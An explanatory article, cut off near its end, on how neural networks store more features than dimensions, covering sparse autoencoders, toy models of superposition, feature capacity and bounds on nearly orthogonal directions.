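# How sparse features share a representation space: superposition, sparse autoencoders and the case for hyperbolic geometry

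## What does it mean for features to share a space?

Superposition occurs when a neural network represents more properties of its input than its internal vectors have dimensions. At every layer, a language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called an activation. Researchers treat the activation as a point in the layer's representation space, which has one dimension for each number in the list. The number of dimensions, d, may be 512 in small research models and runs to thousands in larger ones. The properties a model could usefully represent (that a text is in French, that it concerns tennis, that a bracket is still open) surely outnumber these dimensions. They therefore have to share the space, and finding out which ones a model has represented requires a way to separate them.

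### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. In the simplest account, feature i has a direction of its own, a vector $a_i$ of length 1, and the activation x is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength $f_i$ with which its feature is present:

$$x = f_1 a_1 + f_2 a_2 + \dots + f_N a_N$$

N is the number of features in the network, and on any one input nearly all the strengths are zero. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) described activations this way and popularised the name "linear representation hypothesis". The word "linear" covers only the last step, from strengths to vector. For example, the network computes a complicated function of a text's words to determine whether the text concerns tennis, and then simply adds the tennis direction.

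The idea predates today's language models. In word embeddings, which are vectors for single words, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", as if gender were a fixed step through the space. Such analogies don't always work. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one well-known set of embeddings scored 75% on an early analogy test but under 30% on a larger one. It also reports 447 new papers using the hypothesis's name in 2025, up from 2 in 2022. A substantial fraction of the literature assumes the hypothesis to justify a method without testing it.

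The idea that features are directions is still a hypothesis. Lewis Smith's 2024 essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* separates a weak form, in which some features are directions, from a strong form, in which all of them are. Smith considers the weak form well supported and the strong form "much more speculative". A method that searches for directions can find real ones even if only the weak form holds, but it can't account for a whole activation unless something close to the strong form is true. The strong form already has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle.

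The hypothesis is hard to test because the result depends on which features researchers look for. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes, which predict a property from a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy, which looked like evidence against linear representation. The probes reached 99% when researchers instead used them to distinguish the pieces of the player to move from the opponent's. A failed search may therefore mean that the model doesn't represent the information linearly, or only that the researchers looked for the wrong features.

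### Overlap and interference

Suppose two features have directions $a_1$ and $a_2$, which are vectors of length 1 that lie 80 degrees apart. If the first feature is present with strength 1 and the second is absent, the activation is just $a_1$. The obvious way to read the second feature is to take the inner product of the activation with $a_2$, which here equals the cosine of 80 degrees, or about 0.17. The second feature therefore reads as 0.17 even though it is absent, and this false reading is called interference.

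A different probe can reduce this interference. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish the direction $a_i$ along which a network writes a feature from the probe $b_i$ that reads it, and measure interference by the inner product of $b_i$ with every other feature's direction. In their example, "cat" and "happy" have overlapping directions, but each has a probe perpendicular to the other's direction, so both features can be read exactly. In the 80-degree pair, tilting the second probe by 10 degrees makes it perpendicular to $a_1$ and removes the false 0.17. Lengthening the probe by 1.5% then restores the second feature's reading to its correct value.

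Tilting the probe stops working when there is a third feature. Suppose $a_3$ lies in the same plane, another 80 degrees beyond $a_2$. The original probe for the second feature would have picked up 0.17 from $a_3$, but the tilted probe picks up 0.35. Removing the interference from the first feature has therefore doubled the interference from the third. No choice of probes can remove the interference from all three readings, because a plane has only two dimensions. The same problem occurs whenever the number of features N exceeds the number of dimensions d. When there are enough dimensions, probes can be chosen to remove the interference between overlapping directions.

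Elhage and colleagues define superposition as having more features than dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, add a requirement that some decoder of a stated kind must be able to recover each feature to within a stated tolerance. Without this requirement, a million features assigned to a single dimension would count as stored. Whether features are in superposition then depends on the decoder, which is why *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) distinguishes linear superposition, where a linear decoder suffices, from the non-linear kind. Shi and colleagues give the smallest example, two features in one dimension. Every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, while a decoder with one simple non-linearity recovers both features almost perfectly once they are rare enough.

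That non-linearity is usually the ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If we subtract 0.2 from each reading in the 80-degree example before applying the ReLU, the false 0.17 becomes zero and the true 1 becomes 0.8. This removes the interference but also weakens the true signal. Rarity also helps, as Elhage and colleagues stress, because two features that seldom occur together seldom interfere with each other. Their toy models, tiny networks with known features, learned to use both effects.

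Directions 80 degrees apart are also close together by the standards of a large layer. The typical cosine between random directions shrinks as one over the square root of d, so in 4,096 dimensions it is around 0.016. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic data, summarizes a whole set of directions with the mean max cosine, which is each feature's largest absolute cosine with any other feature, averaged over all features. A value of zero means that all the directions are at right angles to each other.

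### How a sparse autoencoder works

In the 1990s, Bruno Olshausen and David Field studied how to recover a few active causes from fewer measurements than there are possible causes, which they called sparse coding. Later work on compressed sensing established conditions under which recovery is guaranteed to succeed. The 2022 toy models gave researchers a reason to expect the same structure inside neural networks, and in 2023 two groups applied a simple version of sparse coding to language models. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues published first. Their paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, credits earlier work by Yun and colleagues and by Sharkey and colleagues. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues published *Towards Monosemanticity* a month later.

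A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. The set is its dictionary, and m is the number of directions in it. The language model itself stays as it is. Researchers run text through it, record the activations at one layer (8 billion of them in Bricken and colleagues' case) and train the SAE on those. For each activation x, an encoder first computes m scores, one per dictionary entry:

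$$u = E(x - b) + c$$

Here E is a matrix with m rows and d columns, and b and c are learned offsets. A sparsifying function σ then sets most of the scores to zero, which leaves the activations of the latents, $z = \sigma(u)$. The decoder adds up the dictionary directions $v_j$ in the proportions that remain:

$$\hat{x} = b + z_1 v_1 + z_2 v_2 + \dots + z_m v_m$$

Training adjusts the encoder, the offsets and the directions so as to lower a loss with two parts, the squared error of the reconstruction and a penalty S on using many latents, with a weight λ that the trainer sets:

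$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

The designs differ mainly in σ and S. Bricken and colleagues used the ReLU with an L1 penalty, the sum of all latent activations. This penalty makes the SAE underestimate every strength, even for features it has correctly identified. If the true strength is 1 and one latent with a direction of length 1 accounts for it, the loss is $(1 - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = 1 - \lambda/2$. Training must also keep the directions at a fixed length, because otherwise it could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to match.

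Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoid the sparsity penalty. Their TopK function keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero, so the loss is just reconstruction error plus an auxiliary term that keeps latents from becoming permanently inactive. The drawback is that every input gets the same number of latents, however simple or complex it is. BatchTopK, a later variant, instead fixes the total for a batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more latents than others.

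*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold θ. Scores above θ pass through unchanged, and lower scores become zero. With θ at 0.3, the readings from the 80-degree example become 0 and 1, whereas the shifted ReLU gave 0 and 0.8. The training penalty is L0, the number of active latents, so it doesn't depend on how large their activations are. This count changes in whole-number jumps, which gives training no slope to follow, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the slope from scores close to the threshold.

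A latent is one dictionary entry together with its activation. Its encoder row detects something, and its decoder direction writes it back. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent in a small model that fires on some apostrophes, and when they removed its contribution, the model became less likely to predict an "s" next. Other latents cover the apostrophes in "we'll" and "don't". The loss cannot settle whether "apostrophe" is one feature or several narrower ones, because it rewards only accurate and sparse reconstruction. A latent is therefore best regarded as an estimate of a feature, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) treats the recovery of a network's own structure as a separate outcome that needs separate evidence.

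### Three limits that all look like a budget

A "fixed budget of features" could refer to any of three numbers, which are easily confused with a fourth, the number of features actually present.

| Number | What it counts | Who sets it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | Dimensions of the representation space | The network's designers | 512 in the layer that Bricken and colleagues studied |
| m | Directions in the SAE's dictionary | Whoever trains the SAE | 512 to 131,072 for that same layer |
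| k | Latents active on one input | Whoever trains the SAE, directly or through λ | 32 in one series of runs by Gao and colleagues |
| N | Features in the network | Nobody; it results from training | Unknown |

Nobody knows N for any real language model. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) calls it "unknown (and likely very large)". The size of the largest trained dictionary is a poor guide. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations, and 7% of the latents never fired. When they replaced the real activations with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. The reconstructions were missing something, which could be millions more features or structure that is not made of directions. Low reconstruction error would not reveal N either. Gao and colleagues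 point out that an SAE with infinitely many latents, only one active at a time, could spread its directions over the whole space and reconstruct every activation perfectly without explaining anything.

There may be no definite N to find. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Peng and colleagues proved a theorem for the case where a sparse set of features generates the activations exactly and the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. In that case, any smaller dictionary that still describes every activation exactly must use at least twice as many entries on some inputs. N is therefore well defined if the linear representation hypothesis holds in a strong form, but the theorem doesn't establish whether it does.

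A network can have too few dimensions for its features, and an SAE can have too few latents for them. Either problem can occur without the other. If a layer has 100 dimensions and 100 features, all at right angles, the features don't interfere. An SAE with 50 latents still can't give each feature its own latent, so it must omit some or blend them. In the earlier example of three features in a plane, an SAE with three latents may find all three directions exactly, but they will still overlap because the overlap is in the network. The limit on active latents, k, can also be too small by itself. If 40 features are present and k is 32, at least eight of them get no latent of their own on that input, however large the dictionary.

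A dictionary with more latents can be trained on the same activations, but adding dimensions to the representation space requires a different network. A paper that reports blended or missing latents in a small dictionary has not shown that the network had too few dimensions, because the dictionary may have had too few latents.

### Would another geometry help?

A space of dimension d holds at most d directions at right angles to one another, because such directions are linearly independent. A network with more features than dimensions therefore cannot avoid overlap. The measured amount of overlap depends on how the space is scaled, because, as Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, angles and cosines require a choice of inner product, although summing directions does not. Rescaling can move overlap from one pair to another but cannot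 eliminate it. For example, stretching the plane along a suitable axis puts the 80-degree pair at 90 degrees without losing information, but the third direction still overlaps with at least one of them.

A more radical change would be to replace flat space with hyperbolic space, which has constant negative curvature. The volume of a ball in hyperbolic space grows exponentially with its radius, and Lee and colleagues note that earlier researchers used this kind of space to fit tree-like hierarchies into few dimensions. The extra volume might help with superposition if features overlap for lack of room, but a network might also place two directions close together because their features are related. Even if room is short, extra volume alone does not guarantee a solution. Features share a flat space by addition, and hyperbolic space has no ordinary vector addition, so a network would need another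 way to store several features in one point and read them back.

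## When does a network pack more features than it has dimensions?

A network with d dimensions can either give one dimension each to the d most useful features and ignore the rest, or represent more features by letting them overlap. Which it does depends mainly on how rare the features are. Elhage and colleagues showed this with a network small enough that much of its behaviour can be worked out by hand.

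### The toy model

The input is a list of N feature strengths, $f_1$ to $f_N$, which the experimenters generate at random. Each strength is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal likelihood. The features are independent of one another, and in most of the experiments they share the same p. (Elhage and colleagues quote the sparsity, 1 − p, so 90% sparsity means that p is 0.1.) The network compresses the list into an activation x with only d numbers and then tries to recover the list:

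$$x = W f, \qquad \hat{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T x + b)$$

Column i of W, written $W_i$, is the direction of feature i multiplied by a learned length. A length near 1 means that the network stores the feature, and a length near 0 means that it ignores it. The same columns also do the reading, an arrangement known as tied weights. To read feature i, the network takes the inner product of x with $W_i$, adds the bias $b_i$ and applies the ReLU. Training lowers the squared error, averaged over many inputs:

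$$L = \sum_i I_i\,(f_i - \hat{f}_i)^2$$

The experimenters choose the importance $I_i$, which stands in for how much a feature matters to the network's task.

### What the ReLU changes

Without the ReLU, superposition never pays. Elhage and colleagues adapt an earlier result on linear networks to show that the loss then behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1 - \lVert W_i \rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_i \cdot W_j)^2$$

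The first sum falls as the network stores more features at full length, and the second rises with every overlap between features, positive or negative. For two equally important features in one dimension, W is two numbers, $w_1$ and $w_2$, and the expression simplifies to $1 + (1 - w_1^2 - w_2^2)^2$. Its minimum is 1, which the network already reaches by storing one feature and ignoring the other.

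With the ReLU, the network can set $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = -1$, which Elhage and colleagues call an antipodal pair. If only the first feature is present, with strength 0.7, the activation is 0.7 and the raw readings are 0.7 and −0.7. The ReLU sets the second to zero, so both readings are correct. The scheme fails only when both features are present. For example, strengths of 0.7 and 0.4 give an activation of 0.3 and final readings of 0.3 and 0.

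The antipodal pair produces an error only when both features are present, so its average loss is proportional to p², specifically p²/3. If the network stores one feature and always outputs the other's mean, the loss is p/3 − p²/4. The pair has the lower loss whenever p is below 4/7, or about 57%. Its loss is about 19 times lower when each feature is present 5% of the time, but four times higher when both are always present.

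The same reasoning extends to more features. When p is small, most inputs that contain anything contain a single feature, so these inputs dominate the loss. For a feature i that is present alone with strength 1, Elhage and colleagues obtain

$$\sum_i I_i\,\big(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(\lVert W_i \rVert^2 + b_i)\big)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_i \cdot W_j + b_j)^2$$

The second sum no longer includes negative overlaps. A negative bias $b_j$ can also remove small positive overlaps, as subtracting 0.2 did in the 80-degree example. This bias weakens the true reading too, but the network can partly compensate by lengthening its columns.

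### Abrupt changes

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two dimensions on five features of differing importance. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. In a larger version with 20 features and five dimensions, the least important of the stored features shared dimensions first, and the most important ones did so only at higher sparsity.

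Elhage and colleagues returned to two features in one dimension and varied p and the importance of the second feature. The network either ignored the second feature, stored it as half of an antipodal pair or gave it the whole dimension. The boundaries between these outcomes looked sharp because each arrangement has its own loss curve, and the arrangement with the lowest loss changes abruptly where two curves cross. For equally important features, the curves above cross at p = 4/7. If the second feature has only a tenth of the first's importance, the same calculation puts the crossing at p = 0.16, so a less important feature must be much rarer before storing it is worthwhile.

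In a comment published alongside the toy-model paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, leaving out the biases. He found that the best weights sometimes change continuously from one arrangement towards another, rather than jumping. When both features are common and important, he also found a fourth outcome, in which the network gives them nearly the same direction and can't distinguish them.

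### The pentagon

Five is the smallest number of features in a plane for which the network needs its biases to remove interference. Suppose the columns have length 1 and lie 72 degrees apart. Each feature overlaps its two neighbours by cos 72° = 0.31 and the two features opposite by cos 144° = −0.81. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the raw readings going round the pentagon are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU removes the −0.81s, which are the largest overlaps in size, but leaves the 0.31s.

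A bias of −0.31 would remove those as well, but it would also cut the true reading to 0.69. Lengthening the columns to 1.20 and setting the bias to −0.45 would restore the true reading to 1 and keep the neighbours at zero. However, any feature with a strength of 0.3 or less would then read as zero.

The best pentagon is a compromise between these errors. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) derives an exact formula for the loss when only one feature is present at a time. For a pentagon, the loss is lowest at a column length of about 1.17 and a bias of about −0.28. The network then outputs 1.09 for a feature at full strength and 0.14 for each of its neighbours. Allowing this positive interference preserves weaker signals.

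Chen and colleagues also compared two ways of handling six features in two dimensions. A pentagon that leaves out the sixth feature has a loss of 0.0687, of which 0.0556 comes from the missing feature. A hexagon that stores all six has a loss of 0.0482. Neighbouring features in the hexagon overlap by 0.5, so reading errors rise from 0.013 to 0.048, but this increase is smaller than the loss from leaving out a feature. During training, the loss often stays flat while the columns sit near one polygon, then drops suddenly as they rearrange into a better one.

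Regular polygons also depend on the features being interchangeable. Elhage and colleagues took a pentagon whose features were each present 5% of the time and made one of them rarer. The other features' columns moved towards its column. Once the feature was rare enough, the pentagon collapsed into two antipodal pairs and the network stopped representing the rare feature.

### A fraction of a dimension

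Elhage and colleagues measure how much of the space a feature has to itself by its dimensionality:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

Here $\hat{W}_i$ is column i rescaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a dimensionality of 1, and an ignored feature has 0. For columns of equal length, features in the shapes described so far have the following dimensionalities.

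| Arrangement | Features and dimensions | Overlaps with the other features | Dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | 2 in 1 | −1 | 1 / (1 + 1) = 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 in 2 | −0.5 twice | 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3 |
| Pentagon | 5 in 2 | 0.31 twice, −0.81 twice | 1 / (1 + 0.19 + 1.31) = 2/5 |

In each row, the dimensionalities of all the features add up to the number of dimensions. The measure squares every overlap, so it counts negative overlaps in full even though the ReLU removes them when only one feature is present. It therefore describes how crowded a feature is rather than how badly the network recovers it.

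When Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the average number of dimensions per stored feature stayed close to 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity. A likely reason is that d dimensions can hold at most 2d vectors without any positive overlap, and antipodal pairs reach that limit. The dimensionalities of individual features clustered at particular fractions, including 3/4 (a tetrahedron), 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 3/8 (a square antiprism, which has eight points in three dimensions).

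Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem, which is to find how electrons settle on the surface of a sphere when they repel one another. The loss for inputs with one feature explains the link. If the network stores a fixed number of equally important features at length 1 and all biases are zero, the first sum in this loss is constant. Training can then lower the loss only by reducing the overlaps, which means spreading points over a sphere to lower a kind of repulsion energy.

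The analogy is loose because electrons repel at every distance, but two columns more than 90 degrees apart don't affect each other under this loss. Training also changes the number of points, their lengths and the biases, all of which the analogy holds fixed. The sphere in the 400-feature experiment has 30 dimensions, yet the columns form shapes familiar from one, two and three dimensions, because they split the space into small subspaces at right angles, each with its own shape. For example, five electrons on an ordinary sphere form a triangle with one point above it and one below. In the network, this arrangement is a triangle plus an antipodal pair, with dimensionalities of 2/3 and 1/2. Elhage and colleagues suspected that some of this geometry was peculiar to their toy model.

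### Which features get a share

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) defines a feature's capacity $C_i$, which is the same quantity as $D_i$, and proves that the capacities of all features sum to at most $d$. Training then resembles dividing $d$ units of capacity among $N$ features, each of which can use at most one unit.

In the best division, each feature receives capacity until a little more would lower the loss by only a threshold amount, which is the same for every feature. A feature gets a dimension to itself if, even with the whole dimension, extra capacity would still lower the loss by more than the threshold. It gets no capacity if even the first small amount would lower the loss by less than the threshold. Features between these extremes share dimensions. Sharing requires diminishing returns. If each increase in capacity lowers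 the loss by more than the last, the best division gives each feature either a whole dimension or nothing, and there is no superposition.

Scherlis and colleagues solved the problem exactly for a different toy network, one that has to compute a weighted sum of squared feature strengths using neurons that square their inputs. The solution depends on the kurtosis k, a measure of how much a feature's variation comes from rare, large values. If $v_i$ is the weight of feature i in the sum, then for k above 3 its capacity is

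$$C_i = \frac{(k-1)\,v_i/\lambda - 2}{k-3}$$

with results below 0 set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1. The number λ is whatever makes the capacities add up to d. At a kurtosis of 3 or less, the d features with the largest weights can take everything. For strengths spread evenly around zero when present, k equals 9/(5p), so sharing needs p below 0.6. At p = 0.5, only features with weights between 0.77λ and λ share. At p = 0.05 the range runs from 0.06λ to λ, and a feature with a weight of λ/2 gets 0.47 of a dimension.

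These capacities vary smoothly, without the preference for 1/2 that Elhage and colleagues found. Scherlis and colleagues trace the difference to how the features divide into groups. Any arrangement that uses the whole budget splits into groups at right angles to one another, and the capacities within each group add up to a whole number. Elhage's network forms many small groups, such as antipodal pairs, while the squaring network puts all its shared features into one large group. The budget is a theorem, but its division among features depends on the architecture, which also affects whether important features get their own dimensions. With six features in three dimensions, a sufficiently important feature always gets its own dimension in the squaring network. In Elhage's network, it can remain in superposition even when it is orders of magnitude more important than the others.

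### How much superposition can gain

The capacity budget limits how finely a network can divide its dimensions but doesn't show how much the loss improves. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, proved bounds on that improvement relative to a network that always outputs zero. They replaced the ReLU with an odd power, $t^m$, dropped the biases, made all features equally important and made strengths equally likely to be positive or negative.

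Without superposition, the improvement is at most of order $p \cdot d$, because the network can represent only d features. A linear network does no better, however its columns are arranged. With superposition and a power m of at least 3, the improvement can reach order $p \cdot d^m$, provided that p is below about $1/d^m$ and there are more than $d^m$ features. For m = 3 and d = 10, ignoring constants, the network can represent about a thousand features instead of ten. Cubing works much like the ReLU with a negative bias, because it leaves a true reading of 1 unchanged and shrinks a false reading of 0.3 to 0.027.

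The gain levels off as features become more common. For a broad class of distributions, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner showed that the improvement never exceeds order d, however many features there are. Their upper and lower bounds match only when features are very sparse, so the true rate is unknown outside that range. Their proof that a large gain is possible relies on a carefully constructed set of $d^m$ directions with very small overlaps. It doesn't show that a trained network achieves that gain, and they doubt that ordinary training would find such a structured set.

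### Robustness and superposition

An attacker can exploit overlap between features. If many features overlap slightly with an important one, small changes to all of them can add up to a large false reading. Elhage and colleagues tested this by perturbing inputs by up to a tenth of their average length in the most damaging direction they could calculate. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. Training on such attacks reduced superposition, but eliminating it required perturbations 80% as long as the input.

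Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that robustness reduces superposition because the network stores fewer features. The argument uses a distinction that Ilyas and colleagues drew in 2019 between robust features and non-robust ones, which are useful on clean inputs but easily disrupted by a small perturbation. Elimadi trained networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. These networks dropped more features than networks trained only on clean inputs at all four sparsity levels tested, which ranged from 78% to 90%. In a second experiment, Elimadi multiplied the strength of 30 features by 6 and of the other 70 by 0.2. The networks trained on the mix dropped exactly the 70 weak features every time, while those trained only on clean inputs dropped none at the two highest sparsity levels.

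The second result is not very surprising given the size of the attacks. They could move an input by a tenth of the average input length, or about 1 with these feature strengths, while a weak feature never exceeded 0.2. An attacker could therefore erase or fake any weak feature, so storing it was of little use. The experiment supports Elimadi's explanation for features weak enough to be erased or faked in this way. It doesn't show what happens to features near the attack's size limit, or in a trained image or language model, where nobody has labelled the features as robust or non-robust in advance.

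### How far the toy model reaches

Several research groups have reproduced the main results of Elhage and colleagues, so there is little doubt about how the toy model behaves. Applying it to a language model is harder because the toy features are independent, whereas features such as "tennis" and "Wimbledon" tend to occur together, and correlated features are arranged differently.

Tied weights also restrict the toy network. It can't remove interference by tilting a probe, the way the 80-degree example does, because moving the vector that reads a feature also moves the vector that writes it. It can reduce interference only by rearranging the features or adjusting its biases, so an overlap that increases the toy model's error may be harmless in a network with separate reading weights.

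The toy network is also given its features as input and trained to reconstruct each of them. A language model has to compute its features from text, and it keeps them only to the extent that they help predict more text. Elhage and colleagues partly addressed this difference with a second network, which had to compute the absolute values of 100 features using 40 neurons. It too used superposition once the features were sparse enough. In both networks, though, the experimenters knew all the features and could check their measurements against them. Nobody has a list of all the features in a language model, so nobody can calculate its $D_i$ directly or confirm that its features form pairs and pentagons. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to carry over to real networks but were much less sure about the geometry.

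## Do nearly orthogonal directions run out?

Among any five features in a plane, at least one pair has a cosine of 0.81 or more in absolute value, which is the largest overlap in a regular pentagon. A language model's layer has thousands of dimensions and much more room. In 4,096 dimensions, more than 10¹⁷ directions fit without any pair exceeding a cosine of 0.2. Directions are plentiful, but keeping their overlaps very small takes many more dimensions. For the same 4,096 dimensions, the calculation guarantees only 28,000 directions at a cosine limit of 0.1, and at 0.05 it guarantees fewer than the 4,096 perpendicular axes.

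### Random directions

The cosine between a random direction in d dimensions and a fixed one is zero on average, because positive and negative values are equally likely. Its typical size is $1/\sqrt{d}$. Since the random direction is equally likely to point anywhere, we can take the fixed one as the first axis, and the cosine is then the first coordinate of a random unit vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/d. The typical size of the cosine is therefore 0.036 in 768 dimensions and 0.011 in 8,192.

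Cosines much larger than this are rare, because the distribution is close to a bell curve. The chance that a random cosine exceeds t in size is at most $2e^{-dt^2/2}$. In a set of N random directions, each one has about N others to overlap with, and its largest cosine tends to lie near the value that only one in N exceeds. Setting the chance equal to 1/N and dropping a small term gives

$$\text{mean max cosine} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{d}}$$

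The result depends on the number of directions only through its logarithm. Going from a million directions to a trillion raises it by 41%, and doubling the dimension cancels that increase.

The formula gives slightly high values. A more exact calculation treats the pairs as independent and uses the distribution of the squared cosine, which is a beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (d − 1)/2.

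| Random directions | Dimensions | Simple formula | More exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 768 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 1 billion | 2,048 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 10 trillion | 8,192 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

Ten trillion directions is roughly one for every token in a large training run, a generous guess at how many features a model could have. The synthetic benchmark SynthSAEBench has about 16,000 features in 768 dimensions, with a mean max cosine of 0.14. By this measure, it is more crowded than ten trillion random directions in 8,192 dimensions.

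The formula also gives the right baseline for measurements. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) compared 16,384 dictionary directions from fine-tuned models with a published dictionary for the base model, in 3,584 dimensions. Each direction's largest cosine with the other dictionary averaged about 0.071. This average is no sign of alignment, because the largest of 16,384 random cosines also averages about 0.07. The paper concludes that the alignment is weak but real because it uses a baseline of about 0, which is the average of a single random cosine. However, 0.01 to 0.02% of the directions had a match above 0.7, which would practically never happen by chance.

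### The worst pair

Mean max cosine is an average over features, so it can be low even when a few pairs have very large cosines. Coherence measures the worst pair, as the largest absolute cosine between any two directions in the set. A random set of N directions has about N²/2 pairs, and by the same argument the largest of their cosines is near $\sqrt{4 \ln N / d}$, about 1.4 times the mean max cosine. For 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, more exact values are 0.21 for coherence and 0.15 for mean max cosine.

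Coherence and mean max cosine can differ greatly when the directions aren't random. If two of the 16,384 directions coincide, coherence jumps to 1, while mean max cosine rises by only 0.0001. Coherence is therefore the safer guarantee, though mean max cosine better describes a typical feature.

### What a small tolerance costs

Suppose that no two directions may have a cosine above ε in size. Among N random directions, the expected number of pairs that break this rule is at most $N^2 e^{-\varepsilon^2 d/2}$. If N is below $e^{\varepsilon^2 d/4}$, the expected number is below 1, so at least some random draws contain no bad pair. At least that many directions must therefore fit:

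$$N_{\max} \ge e^{\varepsilon^2 d / 4}$$

N nearly orthogonal directions need at most about $4 \ln N / \varepsilon^2$ dimensions. This is a case of the 1984 Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. Under that lemma, N points fit into on the order of $\ln N / \varepsilon^2$ dimensions with every distance nearly preserved. *Waring Rank, Parameterized and Exact Algorithms* (2018) uses the lemma in this form, for unit vectors with small overlaps.

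The exponent contains ε squared, so halving the tolerance takes the fourth root of the count. For 4,096 dimensions the simple formulas give these numbers:

| Tolerance ε | Angle | Directions with coherence at most ε | Directions with mean max cosine near ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 78° | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10³⁵ |
| 0.1 | 84° | 28,000 | 780 million |
| 0.05 | 87° | 13 | 170 |

Random placement is no use at the tolerance in the last row. It gives only 13 directions, although 4,096 perpendicular ones fit. The choice of measure also matters a great deal. At a tolerance of 0.1, a layer has room for 780 million directions if it can function with a few bad pairs, but only 28,000 are guaranteed if every pair must meet the tolerance.

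A network also needs to recover individual directions after several are added together. Shi and colleagues point out that keeping each pair nearly orthogonal doesn't guarantee this, because small overlaps can accumulate.

### The Welch bound

Random placement gives a lower bound on how many directions fit. To find out how much better another arrangement could do, we need a limit that holds for every arrangement. Lloyd Welch published the best-known such limit in 1974.

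Write all the cosines into a table with N rows and N columns. The diagonal entries are 1, because each direction has a cosine of 1 with itself, so they add up to N. The directions lie in d dimensions, so the table, regarded as a matrix, has at most d nonzero eigenvalues. These also add up to N. The sum of their squares equals the sum of all the squared entries, and it is smallest when each eigenvalue is N/d, which makes it N²/d. Subtracting the N diagonal entries and averaging over the N(N − 1) others gives

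$$\text{mean squared cosine} \ge \frac{N - d}{d\,(N - 1)}$$

The largest cosine, in absolute value, is at least the square root of this. For five directions in a plane, the floor on the average squared cosine is 3/8. The pentagon meets it exactly, since its squared cosines of 0.10 and 0.65 average 0.375. But its largest cosine is 0.81 in absolute value, well above the square root of the floor, 0.61.

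When N is much larger than d, the lower bound on the mean squared cosine is about 1/d. Random directions already have this mean, so no arrangement can make it noticeably lower. A careful arrangement can only make the overlaps more even, so that few are far above $1/\sqrt{d}$.

A low average therefore proves little about a set. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) gives the extreme example of a set made of several copies of the same perpendicular axes. This set meets the floor exactly, but no method of reading can distinguish two features that share an axis.

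Borobia and colleagues prove that the same lower bound holds for any set of separate linear probes that each read their own feature at full strength. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that this quantity was already familiar in frame theory, the branch of mathematics that studies overcomplete sets of vectors.

Probes can lower the reconstruction error if they don't have to read each feature at full strength. Shi and colleagues work out the case in which all features vary independently and equally and the directions meet the floor. The best probes then divide the squared error by N/d, but they are just the feature directions shortened to d/N of their length. With 20 features per dimension, every true reading shrinks to 5% of its value, and the total error is only 5% below that of always guessing the mean. Sparse features can be reconstructed more accurately, but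 only with a decoder that exploits the sparsity.

### Can clever placement beat chance?

A simple argument suggests that no arrangement of directions can have much lower coherence than a random one. Each direction is surrounded by a cap of directions that would be too close to it. If these caps had to be disjoint, their total area could not exceed the sphere's, and the smallest possible coherence would be near $\sqrt{2 \ln N / d}$, which is also the formula for the mean max cosine of random directions.

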